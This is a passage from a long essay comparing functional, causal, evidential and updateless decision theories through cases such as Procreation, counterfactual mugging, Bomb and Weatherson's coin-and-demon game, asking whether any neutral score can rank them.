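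The human gets $9 and the better predictor gets $1. Soares and Fallenstein find this result uncomfortable. The payoffs depend only on the two numbers, so the game isn't rigged in the ordinary sense. But the human would have had no reason to write 9 against an opponent known to write 5 every time. If his belief about UDT counts as a prediction of its behavior, the game is fair and a cruder method would earn more, but if it counts as a reaction to the theory's name, the game is unfair.

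### Procreation

Schwarz argues that FDT also does worse than CDT in his Procreation case, in which a man who follows FDT would be miserable with children but believes that his father followed FDT when facing the same choice. Suppose that a happy life without children is worth 100 to the man, a miserable life with them is worth 60, and never existing is worth 0. Suppose also that he would have only a 10% chance of existing if FDT recommended against having children. He then values that recommendation at 10 (10% of 100) and the opposite one at 60, so he has children. A CDT follower whose father also followed FDT has no children and a life worth 100.

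One reply is that this comparison is unfair. The CDT follower is alive because his father followed FDT, so he benefits from a theory that he rejects. If everyone in his family had followed CDT, his father would have declined too, and he would almost certainly never have been born. This reply is somewhat persuasive, like the proposal to give the CDT follower a copy of himself in Fiona's game. But it changes the father's theory as well as the son's, and FDT does better only if we count people who were never born, since among sons who exist, those who follow CDT have better lives.

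A reader of Schwarz's post objected that the case is impossible. If each man exists only because his father faced the same choice and had children, then the same is true of his father, and so on without end, yet the family must have started somewhere. Schwarz answered that he had never meant the case to be deterministic. The man only needs good reason to think that his father probably faced the same choice, which involves no contradiction. Schwarz added that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better.

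Schwarz has answered the charge that Procreation is impossible, so anyone who objects to the problem has to argue that it is unfair. Greene's rule against influences that precede the agent's birth would exclude Procreation, but it would also exclude the very old predictions that FDT's defenders want to include.

### A game that EDT loses to CDT

The argument from riches usually favours EDT over CDT, because EDT's followers take one box. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, constructs a game in which EDT's followers foreseeably earn less than those of some versions of CDT. It has three stages:

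1. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows the result to the player, but not to a demon.
2. The player announces "Up" or "Down".
3. The demon guesses how the coin landed, and receives a reward if he is right.

Before the game, the demon has predicted, almost infallibly, what the player will announce after each result. If the announcement tells him nothing about the coin, or surprises him, he guesses at random. The player's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

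| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every plausible theory recommends Up, which pays at least 40 while Down pays nothing. Their recommendations differ after tails. If the demon has predicted that the player will say Up after tails, he guesses at random, so Up pays 34 on average and Down pays 22. If he has predicted Down, saying Up makes him guess heads and pays 40, while saying Down makes him guess tails and pays 44.

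EDT assumes that the prediction will match the announcement, so it compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and recommends Down. Its followers get 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42. Causal theorists disagree about problems like this, where the better act depends on the prediction. Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT in effect compares the total payoffs for each act, 34 + 40 for Up and 22 + 44 for Down, so it recommends Up. Someone who always says Up reveals nothing, so the demon has to guess at random. Her average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

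The ranking depends on the 400, a payoff that can arise only after heads, even though the two theories disagree only about tails. If the 400 is replaced by any positive number *x*, each theory still gives the same advice as before, and EDT's followers still average 42. The average for followers of Gallow's theory becomes (108 + *x*) / 4, so EDT's followers do better when *x* is less than 60. Weatherson concludes that followers of EDT can't consistently use the argument from riches. He also claims that for almost any pair of theories, there are some cases where the first does better and others where the second does.

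Weatherson exempts theories like FDT from his argument, and FDT does well in his game. It evaluates a response to tails by its effects on the whole game, including what the demon does after heads. It therefore recommends always saying Up when *x* is above 60, and revealing tails by saying Down when *x* is below 60. In both cases, its followers do as well as those of the better of the other two theories. This is not very surprising, because FDT chooses the policy with the highest average in this game, and the comparison ranks theories by their averages.

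Weatherson's game also avoids a dispute about fairness. Ian Wells had earlier described a two-round game in which followers of EDT pay to limit their own options in the second round and end up poorer than followers of CDT. Arif Ahmed objected that the comparison was unfair, because the two players expect to make different choices later and so begin with different beliefs. Weatherson replies that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where a follower of CDT expects the opaque box to be empty and a follower of EDT expects it to be full. If such a difference makes a comparison unfair, one-boxers can't use their greater winnings as an argument for one-boxing either.

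### Paying for better news

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) presents a case against EDT that has no predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin. They will release John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First, they put him through two rounds, and in each he sees either a green or a red light. Normally the light is green 90% of the time after heads and red 90% of the time after tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory after each round, and he is certain he would make the same choice every time he saw red. He now sees a red light.

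Paying can't affect the coin, so CDT and FDT both tell him to keep his dollar. EDT tells him to pay. The reason becomes clear if we count the red lights that John would see over 100 tosses of each kind:

- If he never pays, he sees 180 red lights after tails and 20 after heads. A red light therefore means a 180/200 = 90% chance of torture.
- If he always pays, he sees 189 after tails and 29 after heads. A red light now means a 189/218 chance, or about 86.7%.

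Paying produces more red lights, which makes each one weaker evidence of torture. EDT recommends paying as long as John would give up a dollar to lower his chance of torture by 3.3 points. But people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't, and they are poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-prediction company to send false warnings along with its real ones, so that each warning is less worrying. For readers who think that losing one's memory is itself a failure of rationality, they suggest replacing the memory loss with a twin who makes the same choices as John.

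This problem seems fair. Nobody inspects John's theory or rewards him for a predicted choice, and his belief about his own behaviour is accurate. EDT does better only if one counts cases of torture per red light instead of per person. FDT's defenders can therefore cite this case, along with the termite letter, as evidence against EDT. It doesn't help them against CDT, which gives the same advice as FDT.

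### Letting the theories compete

Letting the theories compete in a population, where the more successful ones spread, might avoid the need to pick problems by hand. Topper (2020) takes this approach in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, with FDT competing directly against other theories. Topper's standard is openly pragmatic. Since all the theories are attempts to maximise expected utility, Topper argues, people should use whichever does so most effectively until a better one appears. Topper also argues that FDT performs well in the standard problems of game theory, and not only in strange cases with predictors.

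An evolutionary contest still requires someone to choose the games and decide what the players know about each other. A simple calculation shows how much these choices matter. In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a share *p* of the population follows FDT, the rest follow CDT, and pairs form at random.

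If the players can recognise each other's theories, FDT agents cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. Their average payoff is 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, while CDT agents always get 1, so FDT spreads from any starting point.

Now suppose that the players know *p* but can't tell whom they have met. An FDT agent expects 2*p* if FDT recommends cooperating and 1 if it recommends defecting, so she cooperates when FDT agents are more than half the population. CDT agents defect and get 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, which is 1 more than the cooperators get. If 60% of the population follows FDT, FDT agents average 1.2 and CDT agents average 2.2. CDT spreads until FDT's share falls to half, when FDT agents start defecting too.

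The second version seems fair, because payoffs depend only on what the players do. FDT's followers are right that they would get less if FDT told them all to defect, since everyone would then get 1. But CDT's followers are richer because they benefit from other people's cooperation without contributing to it, much like the childless son in Procreation. A simulation favours FDT if players can recognise each other, and can favour CDT if they can't.

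Schwarz also argues that natural selection could produce people who cooperate and resist blackmail by changing what they care about, without giving them a new decision theory. A CDT follower who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will stay silent, and one with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. To succeed in a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares about others, which a comparison of purely selfish agents leaves out. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks situations like that almost never arise.

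### How much each problem weighs

Fairness rules give some problems no weight at all, but the rest still need weights. Suppose that FDT gains $979,000 over CDT in each Newcomb's problem and loses $2,000,000 to it in each adverse problem, whatever that problem may be. If *a* is the share of adverse problems, FDT's average advantage is:

(1 − *a*) × $979,000 − *a* × $2,000,000

FDT leads on average only if *a*, the share of adverse problems, is less than 979,000 / 2,979,000, or about 33%. When 10% of the problems are adverse, FDT leads by $681,100 per problem. When half are, it trails by $510,500. If each adverse problem costs only $1,000,000, FDT leads until they make up about 49% of the total. Adding ordinary problems, in which the two theories agree, shrinks the average difference but never changes which theory is ahead.

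The natural way to weight the problems is by how often people meet each kind, though the two sides disagree about how often that is. Counting the problems in the literature wouldn't work, because philosophers can always write more. Yudkowsky and Soares think that problems like Newcomb's are common. In one of their examples, ten people must each decide whether to spend $1,000 on voting, and each gains $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If they all know that everyone follows CDT, they will stay at home unless they already expect the others to vote. FDT agents vote because they expect the others to reason as they do. By the same reasoning, an FDT agent goes to the gym because she expects to skip next week's session if she skips today's. Whether these examples should add to FDT's score depends on how closely the decisions of real people, or of one person in different weeks, are linked.

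Soares and Fallenstein give a reason to put weight on predictions made before an agent adopts its present method. These predictions separate FDT from son-of-CDT, the method a CDT agent would choose for itself. In their example, a blackmailer has an AI system's original code and can release a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident the system will pay. After he obtains the code, the system can rewrite itself to refuse.

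A CDT system reasons that rewriting itself now can't change what the blackmailer learns from the old code. If it is sure that he expects it to pay, it would give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite, because refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying. Anyone with the original code could exploit it this way. Such problems could deserve considerable weight for programs that other people can copy and study, but they deserve much less for human beings, whose minds nobody can yet copy.

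Even when the facts are agreed, which theory does better can depend on which people are counted. In a simpler blackmail case, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a threat that would cost the victim $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay, and he wrongly expects this of 0.09% of refusers. Across all potential victims, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose an average of $900. Among people who receive a threat, however, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. FDT refuses and CDT pays, so FDT does better if all potential victims count equally, but CDT does better if only those who are threatened count.

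Schwarz prefers the second kind of count. He would compare the theories over a wide range of decision problems "no matter how these problems came about", and he thinks that selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test. He admits that he can't prove to FDT's defenders that his test is better.

### An agent that switches theories

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an agent could in principle earn more than followers of either CDT or EDT by switching between the two, using EDT in Newcomb's problem and CDT in the smoking lesion problem. They take this as a reason to doubt both theories, and present FDT as a single rule that gets the same results without special adjustments.

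An agent could switch to whichever theory, including FDT, does best in each problem. If the weights only reflect how often she meets each problem, it seems she can't do worse than anyone who sticks to one theory. But she has to know what kind of problem she faces, sometimes before it begins. A predictor who has already filled the boxes won't refill them because she changes theory on seeing them. And if a mind reader pays a million dollars to people who are going to take two boxes, she can't win both that prize and the million in the box, because she would have to take only one box to get the second. A demon could also punish people for switching theories.

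Often she won't be sure which kind of problem she faces. Suppose she can take an extra $1,000, and knows that the people who decline it are usually the ones who have a million. The cause may be a 99% accurate predictor or something like a lesion. Like an FDT agent who is unsure whether to draw an arrow from her decision to the prediction, she should decline if she gives the predictor a probability above about one in a thousand. To switch well, she has to work out whether the million depends on her decision or is only correlated with it, which FDT's definition doesn't settle.

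## Whether success is counted before or after the agent sees its situation

Suppose a couple's daughter faces Newcomb's two boxes, which were filled by a predictor who died long ago. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says what he would hope for as her parent. If he didn't know what the opaque box held, he would hope that she followed FDT or EDT. If he had looked inside and she hadn't, he would hope that she followed CDT and took the extra $1,000. The boxes and the record of what earlier one-boxers and two-boxers won are the same in both cases, but a parent who has looked considers only the actual box instead of averaging over full and empty ones. Anyone who ranks decision theories by their results has to choose between these two ways of evaluating them.

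### Choosing without updating

Most theories tell an agent to update on her evidence and then choose. She rules out the possibilities that conflict with what she has seen, adjusts the probabilities of the rest, and picks the best act. An *updateless* agent compares policies instead. A policy assigns an act to every observation she might make, and she scores each policy with the probabilities she had before making any of them. She then does whatever the best policy assigns to the observation she has actually made. In symbols:

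- updating: choose the act *a* that maximises Σ P(w | x) · U(w, a)
- updateless: choose the policy π that maximises Σ P(w) · U(w, π), then do π(x)

The sums run over the possible worlds *w*. P is the agent's prior probability distribution, *x* is what she has observed, and U is the utility of the world that results.

Wei Dai proposed this way of choosing in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program that receives a string containing all its memories and sensations and returns another string. The program considers every world that depends on its answer to that input, including worlds where a predictor works out what the answer would be. It returns the answer that makes those worlds go best on average. Dai's first version chooses an answer for one input at a time instead of choosing a whole policy, but both methods give the same answers in the cases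 below.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory, and FDT's formula has the same feature. Under the formulas for CDT and EDT, the agent averages over worlds in which she observes *x*. FDT's formula has no such condition, because *x* appears only as an input to the function whose output she is choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares want the output that "would yield the best outcome", and their formula uses the prior to determine which output that is.

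An updateless agent can still learn. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red. The policy with the best average score starts at 1/2 and moves to 4/9 after one red ball, the same answers an updating agent would give. MacAskill had objected that if an agent's prior favoured avocado sandwiches and she then discovered that she preferred hummus, she would still order avocado if she judged by the prior. Demski replied in the comments on MacAskill's critique that the best policy according to her prior is to order whichever she turns out to like.

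The two methods agree whenever the agent's response to one observation doesn't affect what she gets after a different one. Her average then splits into a separate sum for each observation, and she can maximise each sum on its own, which is all that updating does. The methods can disagree when someone rewards or punishes her for what she would have done if she had seen something else. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* makes a similar point in an author's reply, saying that an updateless agent lets her later acts depend on new information when her prior favours doing so, but may not if other agents would exploit the dependence.

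### Paying for a coin that landed tails

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case of this kind. An honest and accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. He tells her that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money. Her choice will affect nothing else.

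Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. The two calculations can conflict even if the predictor is imperfect. With these sums, paying is the better policy in advance if he is right more than 50.5% of the time.

As with blackmail, the same record of wins and losses gives different rankings depending on which people we count. Payers average $4,950 more than refusers among everyone who meets a perfect predictor, but $100 less among only the people he asks for money.

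Accepting one-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem doesn't commit anyone to paying here. The one-boxer hopes to collect the million herself. The agent who has seen tails knows that she won't receive the $10,000 and that her policy benefits only the person she would have been if the coin had landed heads, so her reason to pay has to come from judging the policy as it looked before the toss.

### When the payer wins on both sides of the coin

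LessWrong's wiki credits Chris Leong and a user called Cousin_it with independently devising a symmetric version, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. He then pays the agent $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid had it landed the other way. Leong's verdict is that an agent who decides updatelessly always gets $9,900 and one who updates gets nothing. Those figures are correct for people who do the same thing on both sides, but there are two other policies:

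| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Someone who always pays is $9,900 better off than someone who never does, whichever way the coin lands. This comparison requires judging her behaviour on heads and tails together, but it doesn't require averaging over outcomes that didn't happen. When the coin lands heads, the prize depends on what she would have done on tails, and if that stays fixed, she saves $100 by refusing. The agent who sees heads and the agent who might have seen tails are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma with each other.

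Leong concluded that we should evaluate policies instead of individual acts. A reader objected that an agent could pay without caring about policies or about what happens in other branches. The agent's responses to heads and to tails come from the same reasoning, so if she pays on heads, she probably would have paid on tails, and she gets the $10,000 in the world she is actually in. This is the usual argument for one-boxing. Leong granted this and suggested raising the price on tails to $200, so that the two decisions would no longer have to match. But anyone willing to pay $100 for $10,000 would probably pay $200, so the change seems too small to make the decisions differ.

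The case counts against the rule that an agent should consider only the possibilities her evidence leaves open and treat what she would do in the others as fixed. Someone who follows that rule refuses on both sides and ends up poorer on both. But this result doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging, where someone who pays on tails never gets anything in return.

In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), Leong replaces the prize with a penalty. The predictor tosses a coin and writes down whether the agent would pay him $1 if the coin had landed the other way. He then explains all this to her, including how the coin landed, and asks her for $1. After she decides, he does $1 million of damage to her if he wrote that she would have refused. Whichever way the coin lands, agents who always pay lose $1 and agents who never pay lose $1 million.

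One reader of the post said he would refuse, since the other outcome of the coin doesn't exist. Another pointed out that the predictor would then have correctly written that the first reader would have refused, and the damage would follow. A better objection is that the predictor is now making a threat, and that people who give in to threats invite more of them. Leong replies by stipulating that nobody will ever find out, that refusing can't discourage the predictor, and that the predictor will never do this again. FDT's usual reason for resisting blackmail then no longer applies, because the predictor makes his demand whatever kind of person he faces.

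### Bomb

In MacAskill's Bomb, an agent who follows the better policy loses her life rather than $100. She must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but it may contain a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation led her to predict Right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right, and the agent can see the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will predict her again.

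Under FDT, she should take Left. Judged in advance, a policy of taking Right costs $100, while a policy of taking Left carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. If she would pay $10 million to avoid that death, avoiding the risk is worth 10⁻¹⁷ dollars to her. Right would be the better policy only if she valued avoiding that death at more than $10²⁶. But now that she can see the bomb, taking Left means certain death and taking Right means losing $100.

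MacAskill uses the case to show that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his rule for choosing when every outcome is certain. He also thinks FDT does very badly here by its own standard of how much utility an agent gets. He argues that a similar principle for near-certainty would serve just as well, in reply to the possible objection that nobody is ever completely certain what a box contains. He finds the advice to take Left much less plausible than even the worst advice of CDT or EDT.

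Demski replies that the problem gives FDT's followers odds of a trillion trillion to one of doing better than everyone else. He compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at those odds, loses, and then calls it foolish. He adds that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some way of reliably putting agents into it. Left is the better choice when judged by the whole process that puts people in front of these boxes. If there were no predictor, only a box with a bomb and a box that costs $100, FDT would take Right like every other theory.

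The comparison with the gambler is weaker than it looks, because he complains after losing his money, whereas the agent in front of the boxes can still pay $100 to walk away. Demski can answer that the predictor would have foreseen a policy of walking away, so the agent would never have had such good odds. That is true, but it concerns the agent's prospects before the prediction, and MacAskill is asking what she should do afterwards.

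Dai noticed that the original story leaves out what the simulated agent saw. If the simulation showed her an empty Left box, a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. The predictor never simulated her response to a bomb, so an updateless agent can take Right without affecting the prediction. FDT recommends taking Left and burning only if the predictor worked out what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

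### Predictors as players in a game

The 2026 proposal of p-FDT came with a separate argument that cases like Bomb belong to game theory. In this argument, there are two kinds of predictor. A *straight* predictor works out what an agent will do and acts on it without visibly changing the agent's situation, as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Nothing important would change there if the agent chose first and the predictor filled the box afterwards. A *counterfactual* predictor works out what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. The predictors in counterfactual mugging and in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes are counterfactual, and so is the one in Bomb if the agent is to learn anything from the predictor's note.

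Ordinary players make counterfactual predictions too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. People do reject very unequal splits, so proposers learn to make fairer offers, and the rejection they are responding to usually never happens.

The next step in the argument is a ransomware version of Bomb. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data, just as the predictor can plant a bomb. The company can pay $100 to get the data back, which corresponds to taking Right, or refuse and suffer a large loss, which corresponds to taking Left with the bomb inside. Refusal also hurts the extortionist, because he has wasted a hack and may attract the police, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. A company that follows CDT pays $100. A company that follows FDT is almost always left alone, but once in a trillion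 trillion cases the extortionist wrongly expects it to pay, and it loses its data. The only new element is the extortionist's loss when a company refuses, which gives him a motive for doing what the predictor in Bomb does for no stated reason.

Demski describes a card game with the same structure but no superhuman predictor. Alice draws a high or low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states his honest probability *p* that it is high. Suppose she loses *p*² dollars. If she shows only her low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can tell when she has a high one and she loses $1. Her average loss is $0.50. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses $0.25 each time. Keeping her cards hidden is the better policy, even though she could save $0.25 by showing a low card once she has drawn it.

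On this reading, the agent who burns in Bomb is following a good policy in the one branch where it fails. Schwarz judges the agent's choice by its result in the branch the agent is in. He calls FDT's advice about blackmail and transparent boxes "insane", and says of someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, "Of course you should pay!" A defender of FDT instead judges the policy, which makes such threats rare. According to the 2026 argument, the word "rational" doesn't settle which of them is right, because they are having an old dispute in game theory about whether to honour a commitment once it no longer benefits the agent.

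That seems right, and it also means that calling Bomb a game doesn't help FDT very much. Game theorists have a standard, *subgame-optimality*, that favours the branch. It requires a strategy to be best from each later point in the game as well as from the start. Demski says CDT's advice in Bomb amounts to accepting this requirement and that UDT amounts to dropping it. The ransomware story makes refusal look sensible by giving the extortionist a reason to avoid companies that refuse, but it doesn't show what a company should do once he has attacked.

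### Commitments that come too late

Much of the disagreement disappears if the agent can commit herself in time. According to LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging, people generally agree that an agent who can bind herself in advance to pay should do so, whatever decision theory she follows. CDT recommends this for the same reason it recommends the operation that turns her into a one-boxer. It would also recommend that she bind herself to Left before the predictor in Bomb simulates her, if she cares more about $100 than about a 1 in 10²⁴ risk.

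Those who read FDT's advice as advice about commitment do so even in Bomb. On their reading, the agent takes Left because she is loyal to her past self.

Parfit's hitchhiker makes such loyalty more attractive. A selfish driver finds someone dying in the desert and takes her to the city only if he predicts, with great accuracy, that she will pay him $10,000 when they get there. Under both CDT and EDT, she should keep her money once she is safe, so the driver leaves people who follow those theories behind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he would be happy to pay. If necessary, he would even strap a bomb to his arm beforehand, set to go off in the city if he didn't pay, but he suggests it would be simpler to learn to keep commitments without the bomb. Some people call paying rational, while others call it an irrational act that flows from a disposition worth having. Carlsmith suspects they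 differ only in their choice of words.

The difference is more than verbal when the agent had no opportunity to commit, because the two sides then recommend different acts. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, the predictor turns up after the coin has landed. Suppose the agent has never thought about such offers and won't get another. Binding herself now can't earn her anything, so on the commitment reading she has no reason to pay. Evaluating her character instead of her act, as MacAskill's Global CDT does, doesn't change this, because the best character for her to have from now on is one that leads her to keep the $100. Under FDT, she should still pay.

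Dai concedes that a version of Bomb works against updateless theories when the agent is human. Suppose the simulated agent also saw a bomb, so the agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated, and suppose she cares only about herself. If she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, because she will vanish as soon as she chooses. If she is real, Left kills her. She should therefore take Right. Dai's theory can't give that answer, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". It makes her care about the real agent and the simulation alike. Dai thinks this matters less for AI systems, because nobody needs to build them with selfish values.

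A reader replied that even a selfish agent would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but imagined her answering that she hadn't bound herself, and admitted to being unsure how to reply unless values like hers are somehow mistaken. Dai proposed updateless choice, so this is a significant concession. If she never made the commitment, its benefits can't be her reason for taking Left. She would have to take Left merely because she would have chosen it before she opened her eyes.

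### Which earlier standpoint

The same reader suggested that she could start following Dai's theory at that point, giving weight only to copies of herself who had failed to commit and had seen the bomb, and would then take Right. Dai doubted that this would preserve her original values, but the suggestion shows that an updateless agent may take either box, depending on when she starts following the theory.

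Carlsmith questions which standpoint updateless theories should use, though he doesn't regard their violations of Guaranteed Payoffs as a decisive objection. An agent who ignores what she has learned could choose as if she were back at the moment before she saw the boxes, in her childhood, or in some state before she was born. He asks why anyone would want to be bound by a child's policy, since children know very little and may belong to a religion they later reject. Making the child superintelligent doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide what the child mustn't know.

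Sometimes the theory requires the agent to judge from a standpoint she never occupied. Carlsmith describes a counterfactual mugging in which the predictor uses the parity of some digit of pi instead of a coin. The digit is odd, and the predictor asks for $1,000. If it had been even, he would have given $1 million to anyone who would have paid if it were odd. To favour paying, the agent has to judge as if she knew about the offer but not the digit, though she may have learned the digit years before she heard of the offer. She must also treat a mathematical impossibility as possible, and Carlsmith wonders how much other mathematics she is supposed to forget.

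Even from a well-defined standpoint, it might be unclear which policy is best. Perhaps the hitchhiker should be committed to paying in the city, or perhaps to refusing the ride, so that her younger self will be less inclined to wander into deserts. The principle of Guaranteed Payoffs would rule out many strange policies, but it can't serve as a filter for a theory that requires people to burn in Bomb, because that theory violates it.

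Demski proposes using the prior that defines the decision problem. This works well in counterfactual mugging, where the story specifies a fair coin. But in Bomb, MacAskill describes an agent who already knows where the bomb is, and Demski acknowledges that an updateless theory in a sense "changes the problem" by going back to the prior. Outside thought experiments, nobody gives the agent a prior. Meacham's initial credences, which belong to an agent with no evidence, would give a uniform starting point, but it is hard to say what they are.

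The choice affects which theory does better. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging the agent judges from a standpoint at which the probability of tails is *t*. A policy of paying is then worth

(1 − *t*) × $10,000 − *t* × $100

which is positive only if *t* is below about 99%. Before the toss, *t* is 50% and paying is worth $4,950. If she has caught a glimpse of the coin that makes her 98% sure of tails, paying is still worth $102. At 99.5% it is worth −$49.50. No change in the coin, the prizes or the predictor is needed to reverse the ranking.

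The best policy in Bomb depends even more on what the agent believes before she sees her situation. Suppose she thinks the predictor might be a fraud who plants a bomb regardless of what people would do. If she would pay $10 million to avoid burning to death, Left is the better policy only if she gives this less than a 1 in 100,000 chance. Most people who heard a story like MacAskill's would be far more suspicious than that, so even an updateless agent with ordinary doubts would take Right.

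A person who prefers FDT because its followers do better has to say whether success is counted before or after they see their situation. In counterfactual mugging and Bomb, FDT does better if success is counted before the agent sees its situation, and CDT does better if it is counted afterwards, so she needs some other reason to choose between the two. Leong's symmetric case is an exception, because always paying beats never paying both before and after the toss.

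## Whether any score is neutral between the theories

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog's 2026 critique, ranks FDT equal to or above CDT at almost every point between pure theory and everyday practice. A follower of CDT has no reason to accept that ranking unless she accepts the score it is based on. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld doubts that any score could satisfy both sides. In *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, he argues that choosing a score is about as hard as choosing a decision theory.

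### One problem with three winners

Whether an agent chose well depends on how much money she would have taken home if she had chosen differently. The theories disagree about that amount, even though everyone can see how much she did take home. By contrast, people can rank weather forecasters without agreeing on a theory of the weather, because everyone can see whether it rained.

Newcomb's problem has only two options, so it can't separate three theories. Suppose the agent can also buy a cup of bitter tea for $100. The tea has no effect on health, but half of all people carry a gene that gives them extra healthy years, worth $100,000 to them, and also inclines them to buy the tea without noticing why. Of the people who buy it, 90% have the gene, compared with 10% of those who don't. The predictor ignores the tea.

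CDT recommends two boxes and no tea. EDT recommends one box and the tea, because buying it is good news about the gene. FDT recommends one box and no tea. Their scores are:

| Score | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the act causes, compared with taking one box and no tea | **+$1,000** | −$100 | $0 |
| Expected return given the act | $21,000 | **$1,079,900** | $1,000,000 |
| Average return from having adopted the theory before the prediction | $61,000 | $1,039,900 | **$1,040,000** |

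The top row holds the gene and the boxes' contents fixed. In the middle row, both vary with the act. In the bottom row, adopting a theory early affects the prediction but not the gene, so everyone has an even chance of the extra years.

Each theory wins on one score, and changing the prizes wouldn't help a neutral judge much. CDT tells people to choose the act with the best causal effects, so it can't lose when the judge scores acts by their causal effects. Likewise, EDT can't lose when the judge scores each act by the expected return given that act. FDT's position is a little weaker because the score in the bottom row favours two-boxing if the agent adopts her theory after the prediction, so FDT is certain not to lose only when the judge uses FDT's own formula.

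Results can still rule some theories out. A theory on which the agent should walk away from both boxes and the tea would do worse than CDT on all three scores. But results don't rule out CDT, EDT or FDT, and anyone who uses one of these scores to choose between them has already chosen a theory by choosing the score.

### Whether there is a fact to find

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* draws the stronger conclusion that no fact settles which theory is better. It lists eight ways to make the question precise. One is to ask which choice would turn out better if a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment she chose. Two-boxing would then earn $1,000 more, because the predictor couldn't have foreseen the miracle. Another is to ask whether people who actually take one box do better than those who take two, and they do. Others concern agents who adopt a theory and programmers who believe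 in one. The post argues that once someone has picked a question, there is nothing left to debate. For example, if we treat choices as little miracles, CDT gives the best results by definition.

The post compares the search for the best decision theory to a debate about the best programming language. Its author doesn't claim to have proved that there is no fact about which theory is best, and accepts that someone might show that competent speakers had a precise standard in mind. The author thinks we would then learn something about our language but nothing important about the world.

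The conclusion doesn't follow from the list, because eight questions can all be legitimate without all being good readings of "What should I do?" Someone standing in front of the boxes, for example, isn't asking which beliefs make programmers successful. A defender of the definitional view can use MacAskill and Garfinkel's distinction between criteria and procedures to argue that only one of the eight questions is about rational choice. To rule this out, the post would need a separate argument that there are no facts about what people should do, because having several scores to choose from doesn't show that.

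One reader of the post compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. Alchemists and metalworkers each classified substances in their own way, and it might have seemed that no classification was best until chemistry produced one that was far more accurate and useful. Another reader replied that the comparison works only if the purpose of decision theory is to build useful agents. People who argue about whether EDT requires them to cooperate with strangers across the multiverse seem to be looking for a fact about rationality instead.

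Another comment raised a problem with scoring theories in money, since losing money counts against a decision theory only if money is what the agent wanted. The commenter imagines buying a used sedan for $10,000, trading it and $5 for a Harley-Davidson, trading that and $5 for a sports car, and selling the sports car for $9,995. He ends up $15 poorer, but he has driven three interesting vehicles in four days.

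### Whether FDT changes the agent

The scores so far assume that everyone agrees on who is choosing. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at MIRI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, MIRI's Scott Garrabrant suggests that FDT's main departure is on this point. Most decision theorists think of an agent as a physical object, whereas FDT's defenders think "I am an algorithm". Garrabrant treats this as one of three independent choices. The others are whether to evaluate options causally or evidentially, and whether to update on what one has observed. Together they give a two-by-two-by-two grid:

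| | The agent is a physical object | The agent is an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, updating | CDT | Timeless decision theory (TDT) |
| Causal, updateless | Updateless CDT | FDT, as its papers present it |
| Evidential, updating | EDT | An evidential version of TDT |
| Evidential, updateless | Updateless EDT | An evidential version of FDT |

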